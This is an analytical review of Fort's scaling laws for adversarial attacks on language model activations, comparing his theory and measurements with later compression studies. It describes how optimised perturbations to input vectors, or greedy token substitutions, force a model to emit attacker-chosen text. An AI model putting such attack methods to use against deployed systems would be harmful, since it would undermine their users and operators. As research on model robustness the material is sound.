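# Stanislav Fort's scaling laws for adversarial attacks on language model activations

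## The question and the theory behind the scaling law

Stanislav Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) showed that an attacker who can alter a language model's internal vectors for a few input tokens (words or word fragments) can dictate its exact output, in some cases for up to a thousand tokens. The number of output tokens an attacker can control grows in proportion to the number of input tokens whose vectors they alter. Fort takes this as support for the general view that neural networks are easy to fool because attackers usually control far more dimensions of the input than the output has.

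Fort, an independent researcher in Prague, posted the paper on 5 December 2023. A revised version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore in April 2025. The added words "and Tokens" refer to a comparison with attacks on the input text that was already in the first version.

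### Adversarial examples and the role of dimension

The subject began with image classifiers. As Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a hardly visible change to a photograph can make a network that had labelled it correctly label it as something else, and the attacker can choose what. (One set of their altered photographs all came out as ostriches.) Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. To find one for an image x and a wanted label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that solves

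minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier, ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change, and the pixel values have to stay within their normal range. Solving this exactly is hard. But a network is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the output responds to each pixel and push all the pixels the useful way, a little at a time.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to many small changes adding up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every input with a positive weight increases by ε and every input with a negative weight decreases by ε, the sum increases by εmn. This increase grows with n even though each input changes by only ε, so it can be large for images, which have many inputs.

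Fort cites this argument as related to his own, but the two are only partly similar, because n is the number of inputs and nothing in εmn refers to the size of the output. According to his dimension mismatch hypothesis, adversarial attacks succeed because the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has, and how far an attack can go depends on the ratio between the two.

Image datasets are poorly suited to testing a claim about the ratio of input dimensions to classes, because they always have far more input dimensions than classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 input dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and ten classes. ImageNet, which has larger pictures, usually has 150,528 input dimensions and 1,000 classes. This imbalance favours the attacker, and reversing it would require an image dataset with an absurd number of labels.

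### A language model as a classifier

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary size V is about 50,000 in the models that Fort attacked. An embedding layer turns each input token into a vector of d numbers, called the token's activations. The rest of the network processes these vectors and scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Choosing the token with the highest score is called argmax sampling. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the process to generate more.

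Under argmax sampling, the input determines the whole continuation. Like an image classifier, a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens therefore assigns each input to a class, and it has V^t classes, one for each possible t-token continuation. Unlike an image, its ordinary input is a string of discrete tokens, so Fort attacks the model just after the embedding layer, where the input is a set of continuous vectors.

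In his activation attack, Fort fixes a context of s tokens and computes their activations. He adds a perturbation P to the vectors of the first a tokens, where a is the attack length, and leaves the other vectors unchanged. He then uses the same gradient method that works on images to search for a P that makes the model continue with a target text of t tokens. P stays the same as the text grows. The attack succeeds if, for every j from 1 to t, the model gives the jth target token the highest score after the context and the first j − 1 target tokens.

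One demonstration used the unfinished line "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" as the context. Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers that represented the token "A" made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it output several lines of a war poem.

Both sides of the ratio are now dials. The attacker's dimensions grow with a and the output's with t, and the experimenter sets both.

| System | Numbers the attacker controls | Possible outputs | Bits needed to pick out one output |
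|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | 10 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Language model, one 512-number vector, 1-token target | 512 | about 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Language model, one 512-number vector, 1,000-token target | 512 | about 2^16000 | about 15,600 |

Fort gets the figure 2^16000 by rounding 15.6 bits per token up to 16. The right-hand column gives the logarithm of the number of classes, which is in effect the "dimension of the output" in this theory. In the last row, the output has a higher dimension than the input, which never happens in ordinary image classification.

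The vulnerability of a classifier with far more input dimensions than classes can be explained geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each belonging to a class. With ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, an input can be changed in thousands of independent directions, but there are only nine other classes it can end up in. Almost any input should therefore be close to regions of every class.

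Near a given image, small pixel changes move the ten class scores roughly linearly. To make class l score highest, the attacker has to satisfy nine inequalities, one for each other class, and has 3,072 unknowns to work with. Barring degenerate cases, there are solutions for every l, and so many that the attacker can look for a small one. In the last row of the table, the attacker has 512 numbers to work with and has to make each of a thousand tokens score higher than some 50,000 others.

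Random noise is a poor test of how many failures this space contains. In *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* (2024), Fort wrote that failures in high dimensions can be too rare to hit by chance yet numerous enough that a search will find one. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues had already studied the shape of these regions in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), which examined the effective dimension of the sets of inputs that a network assigns to a class with high certainty.

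### From a ratio to a formula

If the ratio of dimensions is what matters, an attack of a given length has a longest target that it can force. Call this the maximum target length, t_max. (In the experiments it is the target length at which the measured success rate falls to 50%.) Doubling a doubles the numbers under the attacker's control, so at the same ratio the target can be twice as long:

t_max = κa

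The slope κ, called the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control for each input token whose activations they control. Each model has its own κ, which Fort has to measure.

The input dimension can also shrink without any change in the number of tokens. If the attacker may touch only a fraction f of the d numbers in each vector, the available dimensions fall by the same fraction:

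t_max = κfa

To change the output side, Fort used a method from a paper he had posted four months earlier. In *Multi-attacks* (2023), he looked for a single perturbation that, when added to n different images, would make a classifier assign each image to a class he had chosen for it, for example a cat to "tree" and a tortoise to "plane". Such perturbations turned out to be easy to find. Against a classifier with 1,000 classes, one perturbation could redirect about 160 images at once to their chosen classes.

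He explained this with a toy count that has the same shape as the later theory. Imagine that N regions surround each image within reach, that each region belongs to one of C classes at random, and that the surroundings of different images are unrelated. A perturbation that lands in some region for every image gets the right class for one image with probability 1/C and for all n with probability (1/C)^n. For a suitable perturbation to exist, N(1/C)^n has to be at least 1, which gives

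n_max ≈ log N / log C

With n_max around 100 and C = 1,000, each image would have roughly 10^300 regions around it. Fort states the estimate more loosely, as 10 to a power of order 100.

In the language model version, one perturbation has to make context S₁ continue as target T₁, S₂ as T₂, and so on up to Sₙ and Tₙ. The attacker now has to fix n × t tokens with the same input dimensions as before, so n × t_max = κfa, or

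t_max = κfa/n

This is a stronger claim than linearity in a, because it means that f, a and n affect target length only through the ratio fa/n. For example, an attacker who controls half the numbers in eight tokens' vectors and has to handle eight context-target pairs should be able to force targets exactly as long as an attacker who controls half the numbers in one token's vector and has to handle one pair. In both cases fa/n is one half.

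### Counting bits

So far κ has been defined only as a slope. To work out how it should differ between models, Fort converts dimensions to bits. He needs some such conversion because a single real number with unlimited precision could encode any amount of text. Computers store each number with a finite precision of p bits, and p is 16 in all his experiments.

A vector of d such numbers contains dp bits. Picking one token out of V takes log₂V bits. Suppose that the attacker has to control χ bits of input in order to fix one bit of output; Fort calls χ the attack resistance. One token's vector fixes κ output tokens, which is κ log₂V bits of output, and these cost χ times as many bits of input. Set the cost equal to the whole budget:

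χκ log₂V = dp, and therefore κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

For models with the same precision, vocabulary size and χ, the attack multiplier should be proportional to d. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a model with ten times as many parameters but the same d should be just as easy to control.

For Pythia-70m, a small open model in Fort's experiments, d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,304. One vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and one token takes about 15.6 bits, so controlling a single input token's activations would fix at most about 525 output tokens if χ were 1, or about 26 if χ were 20. Fort's measured values of χ for the Pythia family lie between about 15 and 25. The conference paper gives the number of possible vectors in this example as 2^2048, but 16 × 512 gives 2^8192. This error doesn't affect his later figures, which all use the correct budget.

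The same count appears in work on text compression. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with χ = 1 as an upper bound on how much text one input vector can hold. For a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the bound is roughly 1,931 tokens.

Bits also allow a comparison with a weaker attacker who can only replace input tokens by other tokens. In this token substitution attack, each position offers a choice among V tokens, so log₂V bits instead of dp. If the resistance is the same for both kinds of attack, the multipliers should stand in the ratio of the budgets:

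κ_token / κ = log₂V / (dp)

For the 512-number example, this is 15.6 / 8,192, or about 0.002. Substituting the formula for κ cancels nearly everything, leaving κ_token = 1/χ. An attacker limited to real tokens should therefore need χ of them for each output token, whatever the length of the model's vectors.

### What the derivation establishes and what it assumes

Part of this follows from a simple counting argument. With a fixed context and argmax sampling, each perturbation produces one continuation, so an attacker who controls a vectors can reach at most 2^(adp) different continuations. There are V^t possible targets of length t, so once t log₂V is well above adp, nearly all targets are unreachable by any search method. χ therefore cannot be less than 1 for exact control of randomly chosen targets. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *Memory Limitations of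 Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, showing that the information a model can memorise through a tuned prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

The counting argument only sets a ceiling that grows linearly with the length of the attack. Real attacks might reach a smaller and smaller fraction of that ceiling as they get longer. The hypothesis that this fraction stays constant, at 1/χ, therefore needs evidence.

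Fort's own image experiments give some reason not to take the linear law for granted. In *Multi-attacks* he varied the image resolution r, and the number of input dimensions rises with r². Under the linear law, the number of images that one perturbation can redirect should also rise with r². Fort judged from the plot that it rose with the logarithm of r, which is much slower. The comparison is rough, because he judged the trend by eye and the optimiser could concentrate on the easier images in a batch of 1,024. Still, it is the only case in his earlier work where input dimension varied over a wide range.

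Fort explicitly assumes that χ is constant across models, though he adds that adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) would probably change it. The theory does not predict the value of χ. The simplest expectation would be χ = 1, with one dimension of input controlling one dimension of output, and Fort attributes the higher values to the complicated mapping between input and output spaces. He gets χ by measuring κ and rearranging the formula, so no single measurement of χ can count against the theory. Large differences in χ between models could count against it, because κ would then not be proportional to d.

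Fort concedes that a trained model probably doesn't use all 16 bits in each number. Because κ depends only on the quotient p/χ, a resistance of 20 with 16 useful bits gives the same κ as a resistance of 5 with 4 useful bits. Some of the measured attack resistance may therefore just be unused precision. This matters little when comparing models with the same number format, but it matters more in the comparison with token substitution, where the attacker's choice has no unused bits.

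The abstract of the revised version describes the results as "upper-bound scaling laws". Fort can fairly call activation attacks an upper bound on what an attacker with access only to tokens could do, because changing activations freely includes changing tokens as a special case. But the measured κ reflects what one particular search achieved in a limited number of steps. A better search could achieve more, and only the count with χ = 1 sets a limit for every attacker.

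Fort sets no limit on the size of the perturbation P. Attacks on images normally have a strict limit, and a common one allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. The 25 changes in the "turtle" example range from under 0.1 to more than 8 in a single coordinate, and the search does not penalise large values, so the attacker is choosing the vector outright more than perturbing it.

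Counting bits does not make up for the missing limit on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, an unrestricted attacker controls 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Under the 8/255 limit, each value can still take up to 17 settings, which leaves about 12,600 bits, while picking out a label takes 3.3. The limit therefore only halves the attacker's bits, even though it separates an invisible change from a wrecked picture. The formula barely reflects this difference, although adversarial examples were surprising in the first place because the changes were invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument does depend on the changes being small, since with no cap on ε, a large change to one input value would work as well as small changes to thousands.

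Fort's law describes how much output an attacker can control, but not how small a perturbation can be and still work. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied the second question for images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They tested the same pictures at several resolutions and found that the smallest effective perturbation shrinks as resolution rises, but they could not determine whether geometry, the data or the network architecture is responsible.

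## What Fort's experiments measured

The theory does not predict the value of the attack multiplier κ, so Fort measured it for eight small open models: five from the Pythia series (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion each), and TinyStories-33M, which was trained on simple children's stories. He ran all the experiments on a single A100 graphics processor through Google Colab.

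For each run, Fort drew a context and a target of t tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Both were gibberish, so the model couldn't use grammar or meaning to predict the next token, which made the attack as hard as the bit count implies. In the main experiments the context contained only the tokens under attack, so with one attacked token (a = 1), the model had to produce the target from a single altered vector.

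To find the perturbation P, Fort used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over all t target tokens. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token after the context and the correct earlier target tokens. The search ran for at most 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with all activations in the 16-bit format float16.

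He repeated this for targets from one token to, typically, more than a thousand, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / t_max)^α)

The exponent α sets how steeply success falls as targets get longer. Fort calls the 50% threshold for t_max arbitrary. (The formula in his paper lacks a reciprocal, and this is the version that gives an S-shaped curve.)

### What counts as success

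Fort uses "success" in two ways. When he describes the search, he calls an attack successful if it makes the whole target the model's argmax continuation. A few lines later, he scores each run by the fraction of target tokens that the model predicts correctly, and he uses this score for the curve. His captions are also inconsistent. The caption for the main Pythia-1.4B plot begins "Fraction of successfully predicted target tokens" in the 2023 version and "Probability of attack success" in the conference version, where several appendix captions still refer to a fraction of tokens.

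According to the methods text, t_max is the length at which half the target tokens are correct on average, not the length at which a model reproduces the whole target without error half the time. Fort also scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, whereas a model generating text freely would continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

Getting every token right is much harder than getting half of them right. To reproduce 124 tokens without error half the time, a model would have to get each token right about 99.4% of the time, assuming that errors are independent. On the same assumption, a t_max of 124 would correspond to an error-free length of about 52 tokens if α is 5, and about 22 if α is 2. With α fixed at 5, doubling t_max would multiply the error-free length by only about 1.8. So a linear law for half-correct outputs doesn't guarantee a linear law for exact ones,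 although Fort calls the control he demonstrates "exact".

### Longer and shorter attacks

Fort gives the most detailed results for Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers each. Its t_max was 124 with one altered token, 262 with two, 403 with three, 511 with four and 910 with eight. The last value is the highest t_max in the paper and presumably the basis for the abstract's "up to 1000".

He also tested attacks weaker than one full token. When a single altered vector had to work for two, four or eight context-target pairs at once, t_max fell to 71, 34 and 17. In other runs the attacker could change only a random half, quarter or eighth of the numbers in one vector. A final run varied all three quantities together. The attacker could change half the numbers in eight vectors, and the changes had to work for eight pairs, so fa/n was again one half. All twelve set-ups fell close to one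 line, with κ = 128.4 ± 3.7. This is good evidence that t_max depends mainly on the ratio fa/n, at least in this model.

The published results for the other models cover different values of a and n. If the law held exactly, t_max divided by a/n would be constant within each row of the following table.

| Model | a/n = 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | – | 20 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 23 |
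| Pythia-160M | 31 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 32 | 31 | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 62 | 72 | 75 | 65 | 80 | 67 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 134 | 136 | 141 | 124 | 131 | 128 | 114 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 183 | 145 | 164 | 124 | 121 | 111 | 104 |
| Phi-1 | 38 | 44 | 43 | 32 | 39 | 51 | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 70 | 84 | 87 | 82 | 68 | 97 | – |
| TinyStories-33M | 34 | 40 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 23 |

The rows are fairly flat, considering that a/n varies up to 64-fold, so a linear relationship describes most of the Pythia models well. The exception is Pythia-2.8B, whose yield per vector falls from 183 to 104 as attacks get stronger. The fixed budget of 300 steps may be too short for the longest targets, which could explain the drop, but Fort doesn't report how results change with more steps.

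Phi-1 departs from the line in the other direction. Its t_max goes from 32 to 77 to 205 as a goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so quadrupling the attack increases the target more than sixfold. Part of this may be noise, since the value at a = 1 is the lowest in its row and the weaker attacks did better per vector. The results don't support a straight line, but three points on one model are too few to establish a different law.

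The demonstration with the unfinished sum gives another rough check. Its vectors had 1,024 numbers, the same as in Pythia-410M, for which κ is about 70, so an attacker who controls 25 of them should be able to force about 1.7 tokens. Fort's 25 changes forced the word "turtle". Changing all 1,024 forced what he calls a 40-token poem. The lines he prints run to 51 words and, with punctuation, probably take more than 60 tokens, which is still below the formula's limit of about 70. Ordinary English should be easier to force than random tokens, though, so the poem is a weaker test than the measurements.

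### Comparing the eight models

Fort claims that, across models, κ grows in proportion to the vector length d, so the attack resistance χ stays about the same.

| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 512 | 24.2 ± 0.8 | 21.7 ± 0.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 768 | 36.2 ± 2.0 | 21.7 ± 1.2 |
| Pythia-410M (deduplicated) | 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 ± 2.3 | 15.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 ± 3.7 | 16.3 ± 0.5 |
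| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 ± 2.2 | 25.0 ± 0.5 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 42.8 ± 2.3 | 49.0 ± 2.6 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78.4 ± 5.1 | 26.8 ± 1.7 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33M | 768 | 27.2 ± 2.2 | 28.9 ± 2.3 |

(For Pythia-160M, one of Fort's plots gives κ as 31.2, which would make χ about 25.)

According to the abstract, χ is "remarkably stable" at about 16 to 25 across model sizes and families. That is a fair summary of the Pythia models, where χ runs from 15.0 to 25.0, but it is wrong for the other three models. χ is somewhat above 25 for TinyStories-33M and Phi-1.5, and almost 50 for Phi-1. Even within Pythia, the differences are many times larger than the measurement errors, so χ is at best roughly constant.

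The clearest problem for the theory is the three models with d = 2,048. The formula gives them the same κ, apart from a negligible difference due to vocabulary, but the measured values are 42.8, 78.4 and 128.4. Depth can't explain this threefold spread. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, as does Phi-1 according to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), and *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes Phi-1.5's architecture as exactly the same as Phi-1's.

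The difference between the two Phi models is their training. Phi-1 was trained on code and synthetic textbooks for a little more than 50 billion tokens, and then on coding exercises. For Phi-1.5, Li and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense and general knowledge, and trained for 150 billion tokens in all. Phi-1.5's κ is 1.8 times that of Phi-1. Perhaps training mostly on code makes a model harder to steer towards random words, or perhaps longer training makes it easier. In either case, ordinary training changes χ a good deal, contrary to Fort's assumption that χ is constant.

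Pythia is better suited to the comparison because its models had nearly the same training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built the series for studies of scale and trained every model on the same data in the same order. The 410M model in Fort's table, however, comes from a parallel set trained on data with near-duplicates removed. From the 70M to the 2.8B model, the number of parameters increases 40-fold and d fivefold, while κ increases 4.3-fold. As the formula implies, κ is clearly not proportional to the number of parameters.

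Depth also grows slowly in this series, however. The five models have 6, 12, 24, 24 and 32 layers, and κ divided by the number of layers varies only slightly more than κ divided by d. The most useful pair is Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, because they have the same number of layers. Between them, d doubles and κ rises 1.8-fold, close to the prediction. Fort's table doesn't include the 1-billion-parameter model that Biderman and colleagues also released, which has d = 2,048 and only 16 layers and would have allowed a direct test of depth at constant width.

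Pythia-2.8B breaks the pattern, with a lower κ than Pythia-1.4B despite its longer vectors. With one altered token, both models reach 124 target tokens, and with one token spread over eight pairs, the larger model's figure is much higher. Its figure is lower only for longer attacks. If the optimiser is failing on those attacks, the theory could still hold, but κ would then partly measure the optimiser's performance.

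These experiments barely test two of the inputs to the bit formula κ = dp / (χ log₂V), the precision p and log₂V. In every model, p is 16 and log₂V is 15.6. χ is therefore d/κ multiplied by 1.02, so counting bits gives nearly the same answer as counting one dimension per number and one per token. Running a single model at different precisions would have tested the role of p. At constant χ, moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers should double κ, which seems unlikely if the model doesn't already use all 16 bits.

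### Distance between attack and target

In a real attack, other text would usually separate the altered tokens from the output. Fort tested the effect of this separation only on Pythia-70M, by adding random tokens after the attack. κ stayed near 24 for up to about 100 intervening tokens, then fell logarithmically with distance, by roughly 4 for each doubling, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens.

One altered vector can therefore still control several tokens from almost the full length of the context window away. Distance does not appear in t_max = κfa/n, yet the attacker loses two thirds of their control between 10 and 2,000 tokens, even though the attacker's and target's dimensions stay the same. Some of the loss near 2,000 tokens may come from the window itself. Biderman and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so after 2,000 tokens of context, any target longer than 48 tokens runs past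 the positions that the model learned to handle, but this can't explain a decline that begins at 100 tokens.

### Replacing tokens instead of vectors

The comparison with token substitution is the closest the paper comes to a prediction made in advance, because the theory gives the ratio of the two multipliers with no free parameters. For Pythia-70M, the predicted ratio κ_token / κ is about 2 × 10⁻³.

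Fort took random contexts of 40 tokens and targets of one, two or four tokens. Starting with the first position, he tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that gave the target the lowest loss, and moved on to the next position. Attacking 12 positions this way takes about 600,000 evaluations of the model. The search never goes back to revise an earlier choice, so it can miss better combinations.

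The attacker had to replace 11.7 tokens to reach 50% success on a one-token target, 16.7 on a two-token target and 33.4 on a four-token target. Dividing target length by attack length gives κ_token = 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. Fort averages these to about 0.12, or roughly 8 input tokens for each output token. This makes attack resistance 8.3 for token substitution, compared with 21.7 for activations. The ratio of multipliers is 5 × 10⁻³, which is 2.6 times the prediction.

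Fort writes that he weighted the three estimates of κ_token "using the squares of their errors", and his average of 0.12 results if the least precise estimate gets the most weight. The usual method gives the most precise estimate the most weight and yields about 0.093, or 11 input tokens per output token, which narrows the gap between theory and measurement to a factor of 2. However, the estimates 0.085 and 0.120 differ by far more than their stated errors, so there may be no single κ_token to average.

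Two papers by other researchers are consistent with a low κ_token. In one, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), a search over prompts of up to 10 tokens made Falcon-7b produce a chosen next token in 46% of cases, with targets spread uniformly from the most likely token to the least likely. This is close to Fort's result of 11.7 tokens for 50% success, although Falcon-7b has a hundred times as many parameters as the model Fort used. The theory implies that κ_token should not grow with the size of the model's vectors. But the search methods and contexts were different, so the agreement could be partly luck.

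The other result, a looser check, comes from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that would make Pythia models output each of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and never found one shorter than its string. That puts κ_token for random text at no more than 1 in their searches. But Pythia-1.4B could reproduce almost half of the famous quotations tested from prompts shorter than the quotation, which Schwarzschild and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. For Fort's theory, this means that χ describes arbitrary targets and can be much lower for text that a model has memorised.

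Under Fort's hypothesis, controlling a vector should be about 525 times as powerful as controlling a token. The measured factor was about 200, which is lower by a factor of 2.6. Fort thinks this result still supports the theory, given how simple the theory is and how different the two attacks are. His view is reasonable because few other arguments would have predicted how much stronger vectors are, rather than just that they are stronger. He explains the remaining gap by the model's training, which used tokens and never arbitrary vectors. Unused precision would explain the gap equally well, since the two resistances would match if only about 6 of the 16 bits in each number mattered.

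The test cannot rule out much. χ varies more than threefold between models under the same kind of attack, so a wide range of results would have fit the theory. Both multipliers also depend on how good the search was. A better token search would lower the resistance of 8.3 and widen the gap, while a better activation search would narrow it. The scoring may differ too, because Fort's token algorithm counts an attack as successful only if it produces the whole target. With one 70-million-parameter model and three target lengths, the comparison supports the idea that an attacker's reach depends roughly on the size of the space they control, but it is not precise enough to show that a bit of input has the same effect whether it comes from a vector or a token.

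## Independent measurements of how much text an input vector can fix

Researchers studying text compression and the limits of transformers (the architecture behind most large language models) have since measured nearly the same quantity as Fort's attack multiplier κ. They used different models, longer searches and stricter definitions of success, so their results are a useful check on his.

### Cramming text into one vector

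Kuratov and colleagues studied how much text a single input vector can hold, in a paper presented in Vienna in July 2025. They don't cite Fort. They put one or more new vectors in front of a text, freeze the model's weights, and use gradient descent to adjust the vectors until the model predicts each token of the text from the vectors and the tokens before that one. Later papers call this procedure cramming.

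Cramming is almost the same experiment as Fort's activation attack, since his attacker in effect chose the vectors directly. But Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps and required 99% of the tokens to be correct, while Fort allowed 300 steps and required half. The cramming experiments used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (too late for any of the models to have trained on it), and random sequences of words drawn from a list of 100,000.

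The longest text that a single vector could hold was 1,568 tokens of a book, in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of this model's vectors has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify one token. By Fort's formula, the attack resistance χ is then about 2.5, far below the 15 to 25 that he measured for the Pythia models.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The figure of 2.5 counts every token as 17 bits, but a language model can guess much of a book from the preceding words, so the vector has to supply much less. With random words, the longest text was 792 tokens, which gives a χ of 4.9, and that is still a best case. On average, the vector enabled the 8B model to predict 623 more tokens of random words than it could alone, which gives a χ of 6.2. The same calculation for Pythia-1.4B gives 14.5, close to Fort's 16.3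 for that model. The gap between 2.5 and 16.3 is a factor of 6.6. The kind of text and the use of a maximum account for a factor of 2.5, the change of model for 2.3, and all the differences in protocol for only 1.1.

| Model | d | Longest book text | Average gain, random words | χ from that gain | Fort's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 61 | 12.8 | 36 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 77 | 13.6 | 70 |
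| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 144 | 14.5 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 135 | 19.5 | 105 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 128 | 129 | 16.2 | – |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 257 | 8.2 | – |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 2,048 | 512 | 315 | 6.9 | – |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 283 | 7.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 295 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 457 | 6.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 623 | 6.2 | – |

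The average gain is 10 to 28% above Fort's κ for the three larger Pythia models and 69% above it for the smallest. Fort's numbers are lower even though his threshold was much easier to meet, so his 300 steps probably did not reach all the available control. Some of the difference also comes from the targets, because random words are a little easier than Fort's random tokens. A rare word can take several tokens, and the later ones are partly predictable from the first.

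Pythia-2.8B is again no better than Pythia-1.4B, despite its longer vectors. Fort found the same tie for attacks on one token. It persists with a search of up to 5,000 steps, so his small optimisation budget can't be the whole explanation.

The theory has more trouble explaining the six models with d = 2,048, whose average gains range from 129 to 315 tokens even though the formula predicts nearly the same value for all of them. Kuratov and colleagues attribute the spread to the quality of pre-training, meaning the data, the computing power and improvements in architecture. The older models, OPT and Pythia, use the least of their vectors' capacity. Fort's two Phi models likewise gave different results because they were trained differently.

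Within the Llama 3 family, however, χ stays almost constant at 6.2 to 6.5 while d doubles. Kuratov and colleagues missed this because they list d as 4,096 for the 3B model, but its released configuration has 3,072. They therefore concluded that the 8B model makes better use of a vector of the same size, and that the number of parameters itself matters. With the correct d, the 3B and 8B models use their vectors about equally well on random words. This is the cleanest support so far for Fort's claim that κ is proportional to d in models with similar training.

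### Information instead of tokens

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced a text's total cross-entropy, the number of bits the model would need to encode the text. For the 8B model, the reduction was 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 on random words, although the longest book passage was twice as long as the longest random text. A model could reproduce a text if the text's cross-entropy without the vector was below a threshold specific to that model, and it made little difference whether the text was prose or random words. The Pythia models were an exception, with larger reductions on random words. Books that may have been in the training data were no easier to reproduce than new fan fiction.

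This fits Fort's idea of counting bits better than his use of tokens as the unit of output. His formula counts log₂V bits for every token, which is reasonable for random tokens but far too high for prose. Measured by information, the 8B model's 65,536 input bits control fewer than 5,000 bits of output, or one output bit for every 13 or 14 input bits, for both kinds of text. A real attacker would usually want readable output, and so could force a longer output than κ suggests.

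The amount of text a model can reproduce grows in proportion, or nearly in proportion, to the number of input vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, and the tokens and vectors together fill its context window of 2,048. Llama-3.2-1B was somewhat less efficient with more vectors, reproducing 7,168 tokens from 16, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from one. Fort's longest attack used eight vectors, so these results extend the linear law to attacks up to four times as long.

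Input vectors hold less text than their bits allow, partly because many different vectors produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeatedly encoded the same 64-token passages, starting from different points each time, the solutions ended up far apart, and vectors on the straight line between two solutions produced errors. A vector could reach the limit set by its bits only if each distinguishable setting produced a different text, which is far from true of these models.

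The amount of text a vector can fix also depends heavily on how the vector is searched for. *GradMem* (2026) replaces thousands of optimisation steps with one or two that a model has learned to make effective. With two such steps, it could store 32 tokens in one vector of Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kuratov and colleagues stored 1,024.

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), who don't cite Fort either, measured how much text input vectors can fix when the model can't read its own output. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, they trained two vectors, repeated one of them to fill all the later positions, and had the model output the whole text in a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of a book this way, and 512 tokens of random words. For natural text, the vectors usually carried about half as much information as in ordinary generation. On random words, Pythia-160M,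 410M and 1.4B all reached only about 90 tokens, although the vector length d nearly triples between the smallest and the largest. Longer vectors evidently don't help in every setting, but Mezentsev and Oseledets warn that 5,000 training steps were often too few to converge.

### A ceiling on the number of outputs

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) present a theorem about cramming. They cite Fort in a short remark, calling his task closely related and his results qualitatively similar. They expect their analysis could be adapted to his setting, but they haven't worked out the connection in detail.

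Their argument counts prompts. Suppose a model can't distinguish two values of an input number that fall in the same interval of width ε, and that every number lies between −r and r. Each number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors contains dm numbers, so the number of distinguishable prompts is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

As in the count for Fort's attack, some of the V^n possible texts of n tokens are out of reach once V^n exceeds this number, which happens when

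n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Each input number has p* = log₂(1 + 2r/ε) useful bits. The limit per vector is dp*/log₂V tokens, which is Fort's formula with χ = 1 and p* in place of p. Beyond this limit, each extra token divides the maximum share of texts that can be reached by V, which is about 50,000 for Pythia.

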